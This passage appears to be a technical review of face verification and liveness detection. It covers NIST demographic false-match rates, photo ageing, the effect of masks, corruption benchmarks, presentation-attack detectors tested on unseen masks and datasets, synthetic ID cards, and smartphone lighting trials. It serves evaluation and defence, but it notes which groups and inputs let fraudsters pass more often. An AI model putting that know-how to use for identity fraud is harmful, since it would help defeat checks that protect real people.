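| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

A young fraudster using the passport of another young person from the same country is therefore about 15 times as likely to pass when both are Ghanaian as when both are Polish. Even the Polish false match rate is higher than the overall rate of 1 in 33,000, presumably because the overall rate includes many easy comparisons between people of different sexes, ages and regions. Polish men falsely match Ghanaian men in at most about one in a million comparisons. Ghanaians falsely match Nigerians in about one in 2,400, so a difference in nationality offers little protection when the countries are neighbours.

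The differences grow when the comparison includes women and other age groups. With the same algorithm and threshold, the FMR is about 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The second chart puts young Polish men at 1 in 16,000 rather than 1 in 24,000, so the exact values deserve some caution, but with either figure the FMR for Nigerian women over 65 is more than 200 times as high.

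At the threshold in the example, the overall false match rate is about a third of NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, but four of the five groups of young men exceed that limit when men are compared with others in their own group. In remote checks, a thief can often choose whose document to use, so these within-group rates are closer to the real risk than the overall average.

### Summarising the differences in one number

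NIST measures the FMR in 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and publishes several summaries of the spread. One is the ratio of the worst rate to the best. Another is a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* defines it as the mean absolute difference across all groups, divided by the mean. In the standard form, with $f_i$ the FMR of group $i$, $n$ the number of groups and $\bar f$ their average,

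$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |f_i - f_j|}{2\,n^2\,\bar f}$$

The 2 in the denominator keeps the value between 0, which means equal rates, and 1. NIST's short description omits the 2, which would double every value.

For the five groups of young men in the table, $G$ is 0.32. Adding Nigerian women over 65 as a sixth group raises it to 0.74. $G$ depends strongly on the groups with the highest rates, which is reasonable for security, but it hardly changes whether the low rates are 1 in 24,000 or 1 in 50,000. It also stays the same if an algorithm produces a tenth as many false matches in every group.

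In September 2026 the median coefficient was 0.62 and the lowest 0.25, Biometric Update reports. (The article gives the fixed FMR as 0.0003, but NIST's page and Grother's charts both have 0.00003, so the article is probably missing a zero.) This measure follows accuracy only loosely, as the coefficients of three recent leaders show. Innovatrics' new version, in the top group on mugshots, had 0.55. ROC's had 0.68, and SenseTime's, the autumn leader on kiosk photos, had 0.73, well above the median.

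The order of the groups is similar across algorithms. West Africans were the worst-affected regional group for 97.3% of the algorithms, women the worse-affected sex for 98.8%, and people aged 65 to 99 the worst-affected age band for 98.2%. Eastern Europeans had the smallest disparity for 86.9% and men for 95.6%.

In 2019, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The rates were highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians in the application portraits, and for American Indians in the mugshots. They were also higher for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. The difference by sex was smaller than the difference by race. False rejection rates varied much less, often by factors below 3. Algorithms have become more accurate since then, but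 false matches still follow the same pattern by region, sex and age.

### Why the rates differ

The most common explanation is unbalanced training data. A network trained on few elderly West African women has had few examples from which to learn the differences between them, so their embeddings may lie close together. NIST accepts that under-representation can shift a group's scores this way. The best evidence comes from algorithms developed in China. In 2019 most algorithms had high FMRs on East Asian faces, but a number of Chinese ones had low FMRs on the same photos, so at least part of the difference must come from the software. Grother's 2026 talk also shows low rates on Chinese faces for some Chinese algorithms.

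That doesn't prove that the training photos are responsible, since the developers may differ in other ways. Commercial vendors generally don't publish the details of their training sets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' overview *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Dai and colleagues' network needed a higher threshold for people outside its training data, which adds some indirect support for the training-photo explanation, since something similar could well happen with whole groups. But they compared individuals and didn't control for ethnicity.

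Exposure is a better explanation for false rejections. A camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin loses detail that the network relies on. A camera at the wrong height causes similar problems for tall and short people by changing the angle of the face. The 2019 results support this explanation. Black and white people had the lowest FNMRs on mugshots, which police took with a set-up designed to work across races. People born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest FNMRs on the border photos, which were of poorer quality. If African faces were inherently hard to recognise, good photography shouldn't have removed the disadvantage. The comparison is imperfect because the mugshots show people in the United States and the border photos show travellers.

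Lighting can't be the main cause of the differences in false matches in these data, though, because NIST measures false matches on high-quality frontal portraits and still finds large differences. Lighting may add to the differences in a phone app, but checking that requires tests that vary skin tone and camera together.

A third possibility is that faces within some groups are more alike, at least in the features that networks use. NIST says that false matches arise primarily from anatomical similarity, and identical twins are the clearest case. The figures for women also suggest this, because it would be odd if nearly 99% of the algorithms had learned from too few women. However, developers draw on similar pictures from the internet, so their training data could have the same gaps. For people over 65, such a gap seems at least as likely an explanation as real resemblance.

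Similarity between faces can't be a fixed limit, however, because the Chinese algorithms separate faces that others confuse. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that in 2022 the French company Idemia announced near-identical FMRs across groups for an algorithm that was also among the most accurate. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.25, also suggests that most developers could do better.

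Bad labels are too rare to account for gaps of this size. If 1% of a group of 10,000 people also appear under a second name, about two in a million random pairs of records belong to the same person. The measured FMR among young Ghanaian men is about 645 in a million.

Photography probably explains much of the difference in false rejections, and the software explains at least part of the difference in false matches. It is unclear how much real resemblance between people adds. The Federation of American Scientists says it isn't known which aspects of appearance, such as skin tone or face shape, account for the gaps. Operators can't wait for the answer, but the cause affects which remedy will work. Better lighting, for example, won't reduce the false match rate among Ghanaian men whose passport photos are already good.

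### Photo ageing

Reference images get older even if the population and the cameras stay the same. NIST's mugshots are useful for testing the effect of ageing because police photograph some people repeatedly. The 2019 collection covers 17 years, and by 2021 NIST had a search test with photos taken up to 18 years after the first. The one-to-one track has a separate category for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart.

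Match scores for two photos of the same person fall as the time between them grows, and they fall much faster for young people. Grother reports results from 3.8 million searches with airport photos against a database of 1.6 million people, 10 to 15 years after the first photo. After ten years, a Clearview AI algorithm from early 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men first photographed in their early teens. Some algorithms did much better on this group. Miss rates were lowest for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60, and a chart for another algorithm shows miss rates rising only slowly as the gap between photos grows from 10 to 15 years.

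These are database searches, and their miss rates overstate what a one-to-one check would produce. A search has many more chances of a false alarm. If each comparison has the same independent FMR, the chance that a search among $N$ people produces at least one is

$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N \approx N \times \text{FMR}$$

To limit false matches to one search in 1,000 among 1.6 million people, the false match rate (FMR) for each comparison has to be about 6 in 10 billion. NIST's identity rules allow an FMR of 1 in 10,000, so a verification service can use a far lower threshold and will accept many of the same-person pairs that a search misses. The ranking of age groups by difficulty should carry over to verification better than the error rates. A 23-year-old with a photo taken at 13 is harder to match than a 50-year-old with one taken at 40.

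These collections also mix ageing with other changes. A mugshot from 18 years ago shows a younger face, but it was also taken with an older camera, perhaps in worse light. The people with photos taken many years apart are those who were arrested again or kept travelling to the United States, so they are not a random sample of bank customers.

### The mask episode, 2020 to 2022

In spring 2020, much of the world's population began wearing masks over the lower half of their faces within a few weeks. This was an unusually clean covariate shift for face verification, and developers had designed almost no algorithms for masked faces.

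NIST had no large collection of photos of masked travellers, so it drew masks digitally onto its stored border photos and compared them with unmasked visa portraits. In July 2020 it published results for 89 algorithms from before the pandemic. The most accurate ones rejected about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with masks. Many otherwise competent algorithms rejected between 20% and 50% of genuine pairs with masks. False matches stayed level or fell slightly.

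Masks follow the same pattern as poor light in the score model, where only the same-person scores drop. A rise in the false rejection rate from 0.3% to 5% corresponds to a fall of about 1.1 standard deviations in the mean same-person score, and a rise to 50% corresponds to a fall of about 2.7. The masks were the same for every algorithm, but the mean fell more than twice as far for some as for others. Accuracy on unmasked faces did little to predict which algorithms would be affected most.

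Developers responded within months, and by the end of 2020 NIST had tested a batch of newer algorithms. The best had error rates between about 2.4% and 5% on masked faces. Some were far more accurate than their makers' earlier versions, but a few algorithms from before the pandemic remained among the most accurate, so special training didn't account for all of the improvement. Developers had recovered much of the lost accuracy, but even 2.4% is eight times the old 0.3%. NIST continued the comparison after the emergency, and a 2023 list on Neurotechnology's site still includes separate categories for unmasked and masked probe images.

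Drawing masks onto photos digitally made it possible to test the same face with and without a covering, which isolates the effect of the hidden pixels. The results are less reliable for predicting what happened at airports, because drawn masks are flat and always sit where the software puts them. Real masks have folds and patterns, slip below the nose and fog up glasses, and some people pull them down for the camera.

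### What stored photos leave out

NIST's tests don't compare selfies with photos of printed licences. The visa portraits are image files, so they lack the reflections that a phone picks up from a plastic card. The photos in a collection are also older than the newest phones, so the tests can't show how a new front camera affects a bank's FNMR.

The software in use may also differ from the software NIST tested. Grother and colleagues describe the 2019 algorithms as prototypes that were not necessarily available as finished products. A verification app also adds its own face detector settings, image compression and quality checks. Biometric Update advises buyers to tie the contract to the exact version NIST tested.

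Fixed collections also include only the photos that people managed to take. If an applicant can't hold the phone steady and gives up, there is no pair of images to compare.

Retries could change the kiosk result more than any choice of algorithm. Grother and colleagues point out that a second attempt can remedy a false rejection. If kiosk failures were independent, allowing two attempts would reduce the FNMR from 3.72% to 0.14%, which matches the best visa result with a single attempt. If the failures happen because the camera is mounted too low for tall travellers, the second picture will fail for the same reason and the rate will stay near 3.72%.

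## Laboratory experiments with altered images and unseen attacks

Other researchers have altered stored photos in one way at a time, as NIST did with its digital masks, but on much smaller collections. They have added blur, noise, fog or ageing. To test presentation attack detection (PAD), they usually train the detector without a certain camera or mask material, then count its errors on that camera or material.

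### Thirty ways to alter a photo

In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered three public sets of face photos in 30 ways. Twenty are image corruptions such as fog, motion blur, noise and heavy JPEG compression. The other ten change the person's appearance, for example by making the face older, opening the mouth, turning the head or adding glasses. Each alteration has five strengths. The researchers tested 19 open models and three commercial services, from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent.

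The main set, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), has 6,000 pairs of photos, half of them showing the same person. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. With $\text{Acc}_{c,s}$ as the accuracy under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the summary figure is the plain average

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{Acc}_{c,s}$$

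The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, compared with unaltered photos, under each group of corruptions. AdaFace and ArcFace had the highest averages among the open models, TopoFR was among the newest, and Tencent's was the best of the three services.

| Corruptions | AdaFace | ArcFace | TopoFR | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Sensor (defocus, colour shift, pixelation) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
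| Movement | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Noise and compression | 8.9 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 48.8 |
| Occlusion, frost and spatter | 1.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 21.7 |
| All 20 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 21.1 |

As with masks, accuracy on clean photos predicted these losses poorly. TopoFR was slightly more accurate than ArcFace on clean photos but lost nearly three times as much accuracy to noise and compression. Almost all of that loss came from noise, since JPEG compression reduced most models' accuracy very little.

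Defocus blur is a bigger problem for selfies than the sensor row suggests. In Kang and colleagues' tests, it cut AdaFace's accuracy from 99.8% to 87.3%, whereas colour shift and pixelation had almost no effect. This contradicts their description of sensor corruptions, including defocus blur, as having a negligible effect on most models. An applicant's phone is also more likely to focus on the wall behind them than to produce the black and white specks of salt-and-pepper noise.

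Tencent's very large losses can't be fairly compared with those of the open models. The researchers cropped and aligned the faces before adding the corruptions, so the open models never had to find a face in a noisy picture. The commercial services did, and each failure to find one counted as an error. With Gaussian noise, Tencent's service rejected 48.9% of the samples and was right on 95.9% of the rest. In a verification app, such a rejection leads to a request for another selfie, which is inconvenient but isn't a wrong decision about identity. Salt-and-pepper noise is more worrying, because the service accepted 14% of those samples and was right on only two-thirds of them.

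The averages also depend on how strong the researchers made each corruption. They describe the Gaussian noise in their opening example as light, but the 48.9% is an average over all five strengths, and the strongest adds noise with a standard deviation of about 97 grey levels out of 255. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that the same nominal strength may affect models differently, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur can't be treated as equally severe.

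The ten changes of appearance reduced accuracy less. AdaFace lost 2.4 points on average, and the least accurate model lost 3.4. Some of this loss probably comes from the editing software, which can easily produce a slightly different person when it rebuilds a face to edit it. Making a face older, making it younger, opening its mouth and turning its head each lowered AdaFace's accuracy by 3.0 to 3.4 points, and such different changes would be unlikely to have such similar effects on their own. Make-up, a fringe and glasses, which the researchers added with other programs, lowered it by about half a point or less.

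Kang and colleagues checked the simulated ageing against real photos. AdaFace scored 95.5% on real young faces and 97.0% on real old ones, compared with 96.5% and 96.6% on faces edited to look younger and older. The agreement is encouraging but rough, since the real photos came from a different collection. It also doesn't validate the other edits.

### Old corruptions and new models

OODFace borrows many of its corruptions from ImageNet-C, an older test for programs that recognise objects. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of those corruptions are no longer new to models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur and JPEG damage. A high score may therefore reflect practice with a corruption rather than an ability to cope with unfamiliar ones. The paper introduces six artificial distortions designed to be absent from web images. These suit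 a test of generalisation, but an operator mostly cares about faults that real phones produce, whether or not the training data contained them.

Methods can also rank differently on real faults than on simulated ones. *August 2026 Face Recognition Papers* (2026), a digest from the face recognition vendor InsightFace, describes a study of photos that were small when taken. The method of artificial degradation that did best on LFW-style tests could be the wrong choice for those photos, which suggests that shrinking a sharp portrait does not reproduce the effects of photographing a distant face.

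LFW is also too small to test a realistic threshold. With 3,000 pairs of strangers and a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of false matches is 0.3. A model's FMR could rise tenfold under blur and its LFW accuracy would barely change.

### Repairing the photo first

Kang and colleagues tried several defences, with little success. Reducing the number of colour levels raised one model's average accuracy on corrupted photos from 91.17% to 91.19%. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples to the training data, lowered accuracy. The best of seven models trained that way scored 94.9% on clean photos and 82.8% on corrupted ones.

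Restoration networks, which try to turn a damaged photo into a clean one, helped against noise. One of them, GFPGAN, raised accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise by 20.7 points on average, but lowered it by 1.3 points under defocus blur. Weaker models gained more from restoration. Across all the corruptions, GFPGAN raised the accuracy of the weak SphereFace model by 7.8 points but lowered AdaFace's by about 2. The researchers suggest that restoration distorts facial landmarks that a good model could still use. This is a serious drawback in identity verification, because the network fills gaps in the image with plausible detail that may belong to another face.

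They also asked general-purpose vision-language models whether two corrupted photos showed the same person. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 98.98% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% for two open models. But each of the four accuracies in that experiment equals a whole number divided by 98, so the test may have had only 98 pairs, which is far too few to recommend such a model for checking identities.

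### How a bad photo can match a stranger

Poor light in the score model affected only same-person scores, but some kinds of bad image also raise the scores between strangers. Grother gives an example of a 32-by-24-pixel face image that gets a high score against somebody else's photo. That image has 768 pixels, and a network that takes a 112-by-112-pixel image needs 12,544, so software has to generate about sixteen pixels for each one the camera recorded.

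A face recognition model produces an embedding for any input, however little of the face remains. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) reports that when simulated air turbulence is strong enough, these models begin to treat the distortions as salient features. The same distortion can then give images of two strangers similar embeddings.

A simple calculation shows how this can affect both error rates. Suppose a distorted photo has the embedding

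$$u = a\,p + b\,q, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

where $p$ is a direction specific to the person, $q$ is a direction common to all photos with that distortion, and all these directions are at right angles and have length 1. Two strangers with clean photos score 0. If both photos are distorted, they score $b^2$. A genuine applicant with a clean reference image and a distorted selfie scores $a$, down from 1. With $b = 0.6$, the strangers score 0.36 and the genuine applicant 0.80. With $b = 0.8$, the strangers score 0.64 and the genuine applicant 0.60, so no threshold can accept the applicant and reject the strangers.

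Real embeddings are more complicated than this model. For example, a very poor image may land near somebody's clean photo, which the model rules out. The effect also depends on whether the two images have the same fault. A licence portrait with printed dots and a blurred selfie probably have less in common than two frames from the same bad camera, so document checks may be less affected than comparisons between two poor selfies.

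Grother's charts show that the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the FMR also rise as the head turns further to the side. Newer algorithms are good at finding the right person in such pictures. In 2026, Grother used ten algorithms to search a database containing his own 2004 portrait and photos of 12 million other people. A photo of him taken at 90 degrees still returned the portrait as a strong first result. But this test used only one man's face, and a correct match doesn't show how often strangers in profile would match each other.

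Not every obstruction has this effect, since NIST's digital masks didn't raise false matches. An operator therefore can't assume that a bad image will only inconvenience honest applicants, or that it will always help fraudsters. Grother recommends keeping anomalous inputs out of the network. That makes the quality check part of the system's security, since a fraudster could otherwise submit a tiny or badly angled selfie on purpose.

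### Training a liveness detector on one set and testing it on another

PAD researchers commonly use four public video collections, known together as MCIO. All four contain genuine faces and attacks, but different laboratories made them with different equipment. MSU-MFSD has printed photos and replays on a phone and a tablet. CASIA-FASD adds bent photos and photos with holes cut in them. Replay-Attack uses a fixed display, and OULU-NPU contains videos from six phone cameras.

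In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train the detector on three collections and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each collection has been the test set once. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) distinguishes this from unseen-attack tests, which hold back a type of attack. In practice the two overlap, because the fourth collection brings new cameras, rooms and people, and perhaps new attacks. If errors rise, researchers can't tell from that alone which change caused it.

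A harsher version trains on only one collection. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, did this with 24 large pretrained vision networks. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a small final layer to separate genuine faces from attacks. They also trained two specialised PAD models for comparison. Their error measure is the average of the two PAD error rates,

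$$\text{ACER} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{APCER} + \text{BPCER})$$

A detector that guesses at random has an ACER of 50%.

| Trained on MSU-MFSD | ACER on MSU-MFSD | ACER on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, a general vision network | 4.4% | 14.7% to 45.3% |
| DeepPixBiS, a specialised PAD network | 7.9% | 36.5% to 49.7% |

DeepPixBiS did hardly better than chance on the least favourable collection. InternViT-6B, which has about 5.5 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of all the models when trained and tested on the same collection, but it also did badly on other collections. Size and broad pretraining evidently don't remove the problem, at least when researchers adjust only the final layer.

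Even the best of these transfer results would be unusable at a bank. Suppose both error rates are 14.7% and attacks are 0.1% of attempts. Among 100,000 sessions, the detector catches about 85 of the 100 attacks and rejects about 14,700 genuine people, so only about 0.6% of rejected sessions are attacks. Tests on the collections don't show this problem because attacks outnumber genuine frames by roughly three to five to one in every part of them, as *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

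The likely cause is that a detector learns whatever separates the two classes in its training collection, including incidental features of the set-up. If every replay attack in the collection used the same display, the detector can identify them all by that display's pattern, which won't help it recognize attacks that use other displays. Lorenz and colleagues say that compact PAD networks often overfit the conditions in which the images were taken.

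Leave-one-dataset-out results tend to look better than single-source ones, since three collections offer more variety than one. Some also look better because of how the threshold is chosen. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold where the two error rates are equal on the test collection, which would require an operator to have labelled attacks from the new setting before launch. This is fair for comparing networks, but it underestimates the errors at a threshold fixed in advance.

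Age also limits these collections. Howard and colleagues date Replay-Attack to 2012 and OULU-NPU to 2017, so the newest phones in them are about a decade old. Later public sets added more variety, including low light, but researchers can't use any of the four to measure how a current phone's image processing affects a detector.

### A nylon mask from an online shop

In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on a type of attack that wasn't in their training data. They bought 28 stretchy nylon masks, each printed with a photo of a face, from an Etsy seller. Twenty-five people wore the masks on the face or the back of the head, and the researchers also put masks on mannequins. Over three months, they used an iPhone 11 Pro to record these attacks and 100 genuine users in an office.

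The researchers tested five published PAD methods without further training. Each method had four versions, trained on different combinations of three public collections. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's threshold is set so that the share of attacks it misses equals the share of genuine faces it rejects. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the four versions.

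| Method | Mask worn on the face | Mask worn on the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% ± 0.94 | 6.28% ± 2.96 |
| DGUA | 3.39% ± 2.77 | 4.43% ± 0.82 |
| FLIP | 9.07% ± 2.31 | 5.89% ± 1.58 |
| LMFD | 12.57% ± 0.91 | 9.19% ± 1.29 |
| GACD | 17.41% ± 20.82 | 28.40% ± 32.13 |

The best result is good for an attack that was absent from training. However, a printed nylon mask has some of the same flaws as a printed photo, such as lost fine texture, so it may resemble attacks that were in training. The methods also rank differently depending on how the mask is worn, and none was best in both columns.

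GACD's very large standard deviation is the most instructive figure. It could arise if three versions had error rates near 7% and a fourth had one near 49%. All the versions used the same method and differed only in their training collections. In that case, an operator who tested one of the good versions would have had no reason to suspect the bad one.

These error rates are also optimistic, because the equal error rate uses a threshold chosen using the nylon attacks themselves. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nylon, because the phone and office were also new to the detectors, and the researchers didn't record ordinary paper or screen attacks in that setting for comparison. The back-of-head attacks used the phone's rear camera, while the genuine users took selfies with the front one, so some of the difference between the columns may come from the camera.

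Other masks have proved much harder to detect. InsightFace describes a data set of travellers photographed inside their vehicles for border checks. The best detector had an average classification error rate (ACER) of 26.2% on unseen masks, although its error rates were low on the attacks it had been trained on. Anyone who claims that a product handles unseen attacks should therefore explain how those attacks differ from the training data.

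### Forged and synthetic identity cards

Unlike faces, identity cards vary by country in layout, script, printing method and security features, so a card from a country missing from the training data differs from the training cards in all of these at once. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, Kumar and Ramachandra (2026) found only 53 publications since 2015 that focus on forged identity documents. They say classifiers from 2015 to 2020 worked well in controlled settings but poorly on other data sets and attack types.

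Their own test used synthetic cards that were new to the detectors. Even the strongest publicly available models missed more than 25% of the attacks at a threshold chosen for security. This result is a reason for caution about transfer in general, but it doesn't separate the effect of a change of country from that of a change in forgery method. An operator therefore can't use it to estimate how much accuracy a detector trained on Spanish cards would lose on Chilean ones.

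Synthetic cards are a realistic threat. An underground service called OnlyFake sold images of fake passports and licences for about \$15 each, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents. Generators can reproduce a card's layout, text fields and portrait well enough for the images to pass some automated checks. They are less reliable with non-Latin scripts, and Das and colleagues found recurring errors in the shapes of the letters. A detector that relies on those errors might catch fake Indian cards but miss fake German ones, which use the Latin alphabet.

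An image generator can't produce a physical card, so its output has no ultraviolet-reactive ink or raised lettering, though an ordinary phone photo wouldn't capture those either. A digital image also lacks the noise of a real camera sensor and the moiré pattern that appears in photos of screens. If a fraudster prints the image and photographs the print, the photo will have real camera noise as well as the printer's flaws. A detector's results on digital files are therefore a reasonable guide to how it handles injection attacks, where no camera is involved, but a poor guide to how it handles printed forgeries.

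### From an altered image to a phone

Simulated corruptions come one at a time, but an applicant in a dim hallway may have noise, blur and a turned head in the same selfie. In the score model, a fault that lowers the same-person mean by 1 raises the FNMR from 0.05% to 1.1%. Two such faults might seem to give about 2.2%. If their effects on the score add up, the mean falls from 7 to 5, and

$$\text{FNMR} = \Phi(3.72 - 5) \approx 10\%$$

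Testing mild faults separately can therefore badly underestimate the error they cause together. But the combined error can also be less than the sum of the separate errors. For example, blur may hide noise, or one fault may already have destroyed the detail that the other would have damaged.

Phones also process the picture before the app receives it. In dim light, many merge several exposures, smooth out the noise and sharpen the edges, so the result differs from a clean portrait with Gaussian noise added. The processed image may be easier for the face matcher and harder for PAD, because smoothing can remove the skin texture that distinguishes a face from a print. A software update can change this processing on a phone the operator has already tested.

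Laboratory results are most useful for finding weaknesses. If a matcher fails when only defocus blur is added, blur alone can cause the failure, and the operator has good reason to check focus before comparing faces. The size of the failure carries over less well to real use, where it depends on how often each fault occurs and how the phone handles it. Howard and colleagues point out that NIST's 2023 evaluation of commercial PAD software didn't examine the effects of lighting or automatic capture. Measuring those effects requires scenario tests with volunteers.

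## Tests with volunteers using smartphones

In September 2024, Howard and colleagues had 634 paid volunteers take selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. They ran the pictures through nine commercial presentation attack detection (PAD) systems, each from a different vendor. All nine were passive, and all but one were already in operational use. Every volunteer was a genuine user, so any selfie classified as an attack was an error.

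### Nine liveness detectors in three settings

The volunteers took selfies in three settings. For office light, they stood in an enclosure lit at 600 to 650 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface), while a staff member guided them and asked for another picture if the first was poor. The procedure for dim light was the same, but at 0 to 20 lux. For automatic capture, volunteers followed instructions on the screen without staff guidance, and the app took the picture once it found a centred face of the right size. Everyone did the automatic capture and about half also did the other two, so the figures for office light and dim light are each based on roughly 317 people.

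The vendors had configured their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues counted a system's failure to respond as a rejection. A system passed if its BPCER, the share of genuine users it classified as attacks, was below 3% on its worst phone.

| Setting | Systems that passed | Average BPCER | Median BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light | 7 of 9 (78%) | 4% | 0% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8% | 2% |
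| Dim light | 1 of 9 (11%) | 14% | 4% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few systems failed badly. System C's BPCER rounded to 0% on every phone in office light and with automatic capture. In dim light, it rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. Its vendor would have missed this problem by testing only in office light, and underestimated it by testing only the Galaxy in dim light.

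Unlike system C, system D had more trouble with automatic capture than with dim light. Dim light raised its BPCER to 7% on the Galaxy and 1% on the other two phones, but with automatic capture its BPCER was 5% on the iPhone, 14% on the Pixel and 21% on the Galaxy. In dim light, the Galaxy was the best phone for system C and the worst for system D, so an operator can't draw up one list of bad phones that applies to every system.

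Only system G stayed below 3% throughout. Its highest rate was 2%, on the Galaxy in dim light, or about six rejections among some 317 people. With so few rejections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4%, so G may not meet the benchmark in dim light.

### What "about four times" means

To estimate the effect on a typical system, Howard and colleagues fitted a mixed model, which separates the effect of the setting from differences between systems and phones. If $p$ is the probability that system $j$ rejects a genuine user on phone $k$ in setting $s$, then

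$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + v_j + v_{jk} + \beta_s$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of an error. The constant $\beta_0 = -4.27$ describes a typical system in office light, $v_j$ adjusts for the system, and $v_{jk}$ adjusts for the phone within that system. The setting adds 0 for office light, 1.40 for dim light and 0.70 for automatic capture.

Adding 1.40 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{1.40} \approx 4.1$, and adding 0.70 multiplies them by about 2. For a typical system, the model predicts a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, 5.4% in dim light and 2.8% with automatic capture. When errors are rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so the error rate also rises about four times in dim light. But for a system that already rejects 30% of genuine users, the odds would rise from 0.43 to 1.74, making the BPCER about 63%, roughly twice the old rate.

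The choice of product matters at least as much as the light. In office light, the predicted BPCER is 0.3% for a system one standard deviation better than average and 6.3% for one a standard deviation worse. For phones within a system, the same range is 0.5% to 3.9%. Howard and colleagues conclude that phones account for almost as much variation as vendors. On the log-odds scale, they account for about two-thirds as much, which is still a lot given that the operator doesn't choose the phones.

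The 5.4% is a poor forecast for any particular product, because the model applies the same multiplier to every system. System C went from 0% to 66% on the iPhone, while system B, which was bad everywhere, rejected fewer people in dim light than in office light on two of its three phones. The model also has no term for individual volunteers, although the same people appear in the results for all nine systems. If some faces are difficult for many systems, the results are less independent than the model assumes, and its very small p-values (below 0.001) overstate the certainty. Even so, the worst-phone BPCER rose in dim light for eight of the nine systems, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

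### Limits of the lighting experiment

The experiment included no attacks, so a detector that accepted everyone would have passed in all three settings. System G may therefore be robust or just lenient. An operator who loosens a fragile detector so that it rejects fewer genuine users in the dark may also let more attacks through, including in good light.

The dim setting was also extreme, with at most 20 lux, which is about a thirtieth of the office light and darker than many living rooms in the evening. Howard and colleagues tested nothing between 20 and 600 lux, so it is unclear whether errors rise steadily as the light fades or jump only near darkness. An operator would need to know this to decide when the app should ask users for more light.

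Automatic capture changed several things at once. The light was as bright as in the office setting, but warmer in colour (about 3,300 kelvin, compared with about 6,200) and came more from the front. Apple's face detection software cropped the pictures on the iPhone, and Google's cropped them on the other two phones. Nobody checked the pictures and asked for better ones. The odds doubled with all these changes combined, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the absence of a staff member.

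The volunteers never faced dim light without a helper, as an applicant in a dark hallway would. If the two effects simply added up, the typical BPCER would be about 10%. That estimate could be too high if the app refuses to take a picture in the dark, but some applicants would then be unable to continue.

### Homeland Security's trials of selfie matching

The US Department of Homeland Security has run two larger trials at the Maryland Test Facility, where many of the researchers, including most of Howard's colleagues, work for the contractor SAIC. These were the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration in 2024 and the Remote Identity Validation Rally from 2025 to 2026. Both tested document validation, selfie matching and PAD separately and kept the vendors anonymous, but the pass marks changed between the trials.

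| Component | Trial | Systems | Requirement | Systems that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie matching | 2024 | 16 | All benchmarks, including FNMR of 1% | 1 |
| Selfie matching | 2025–26 | 16 | Minimum: FNMR 5%, FMR 0.05% | 10 |
| Selfie matching | 2025–26 | 16 | Goal: FNMR 1%, FMR 0.01% | 5 |
| Document validation | 2025–26 | 7 | Minimum for both false rejection and false acceptance | 1 |
| Active PAD | 2024 | 6 | BPCER below 3% | 0 |
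| Active PAD | 2025–26 | 6 | BPCER of 5% | 2 |
| Passive PAD | 2024 | 15 | BPCER below 3% | 9 |
| Passive PAD | 2025–26 | 12 | BPCER of 5% | 8 |

For the 2024 matching test, 1,633 volunteers provided identity documents and took selfies on the same three phone models that Howard and colleagues used. Each person took one controlled and one uncontrolled selfie per phone. According to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, which covers the researchers' webinar on the results, all 16 systems could turn the selfies into embeddings, but only 13 could do so for at least half of the documents, and many had trouble with rotated portraits. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* attributes 55% of all errors to failures to create embeddings.

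Once a system had both embeddings, its FNMR was usually low, with a median of about 0.2%. Of the 30 combinations of ten systems and three phones, 23 had an FNMR of at most 1% on controlled selfies and 25 did on uncontrolled ones. Uncontrolled selfies therefore seem to affect face matching much less than PAD. The comparison is loose, because an uncontrolled selfie in a lit building is much less demanding than a picture taken at 20 lux.

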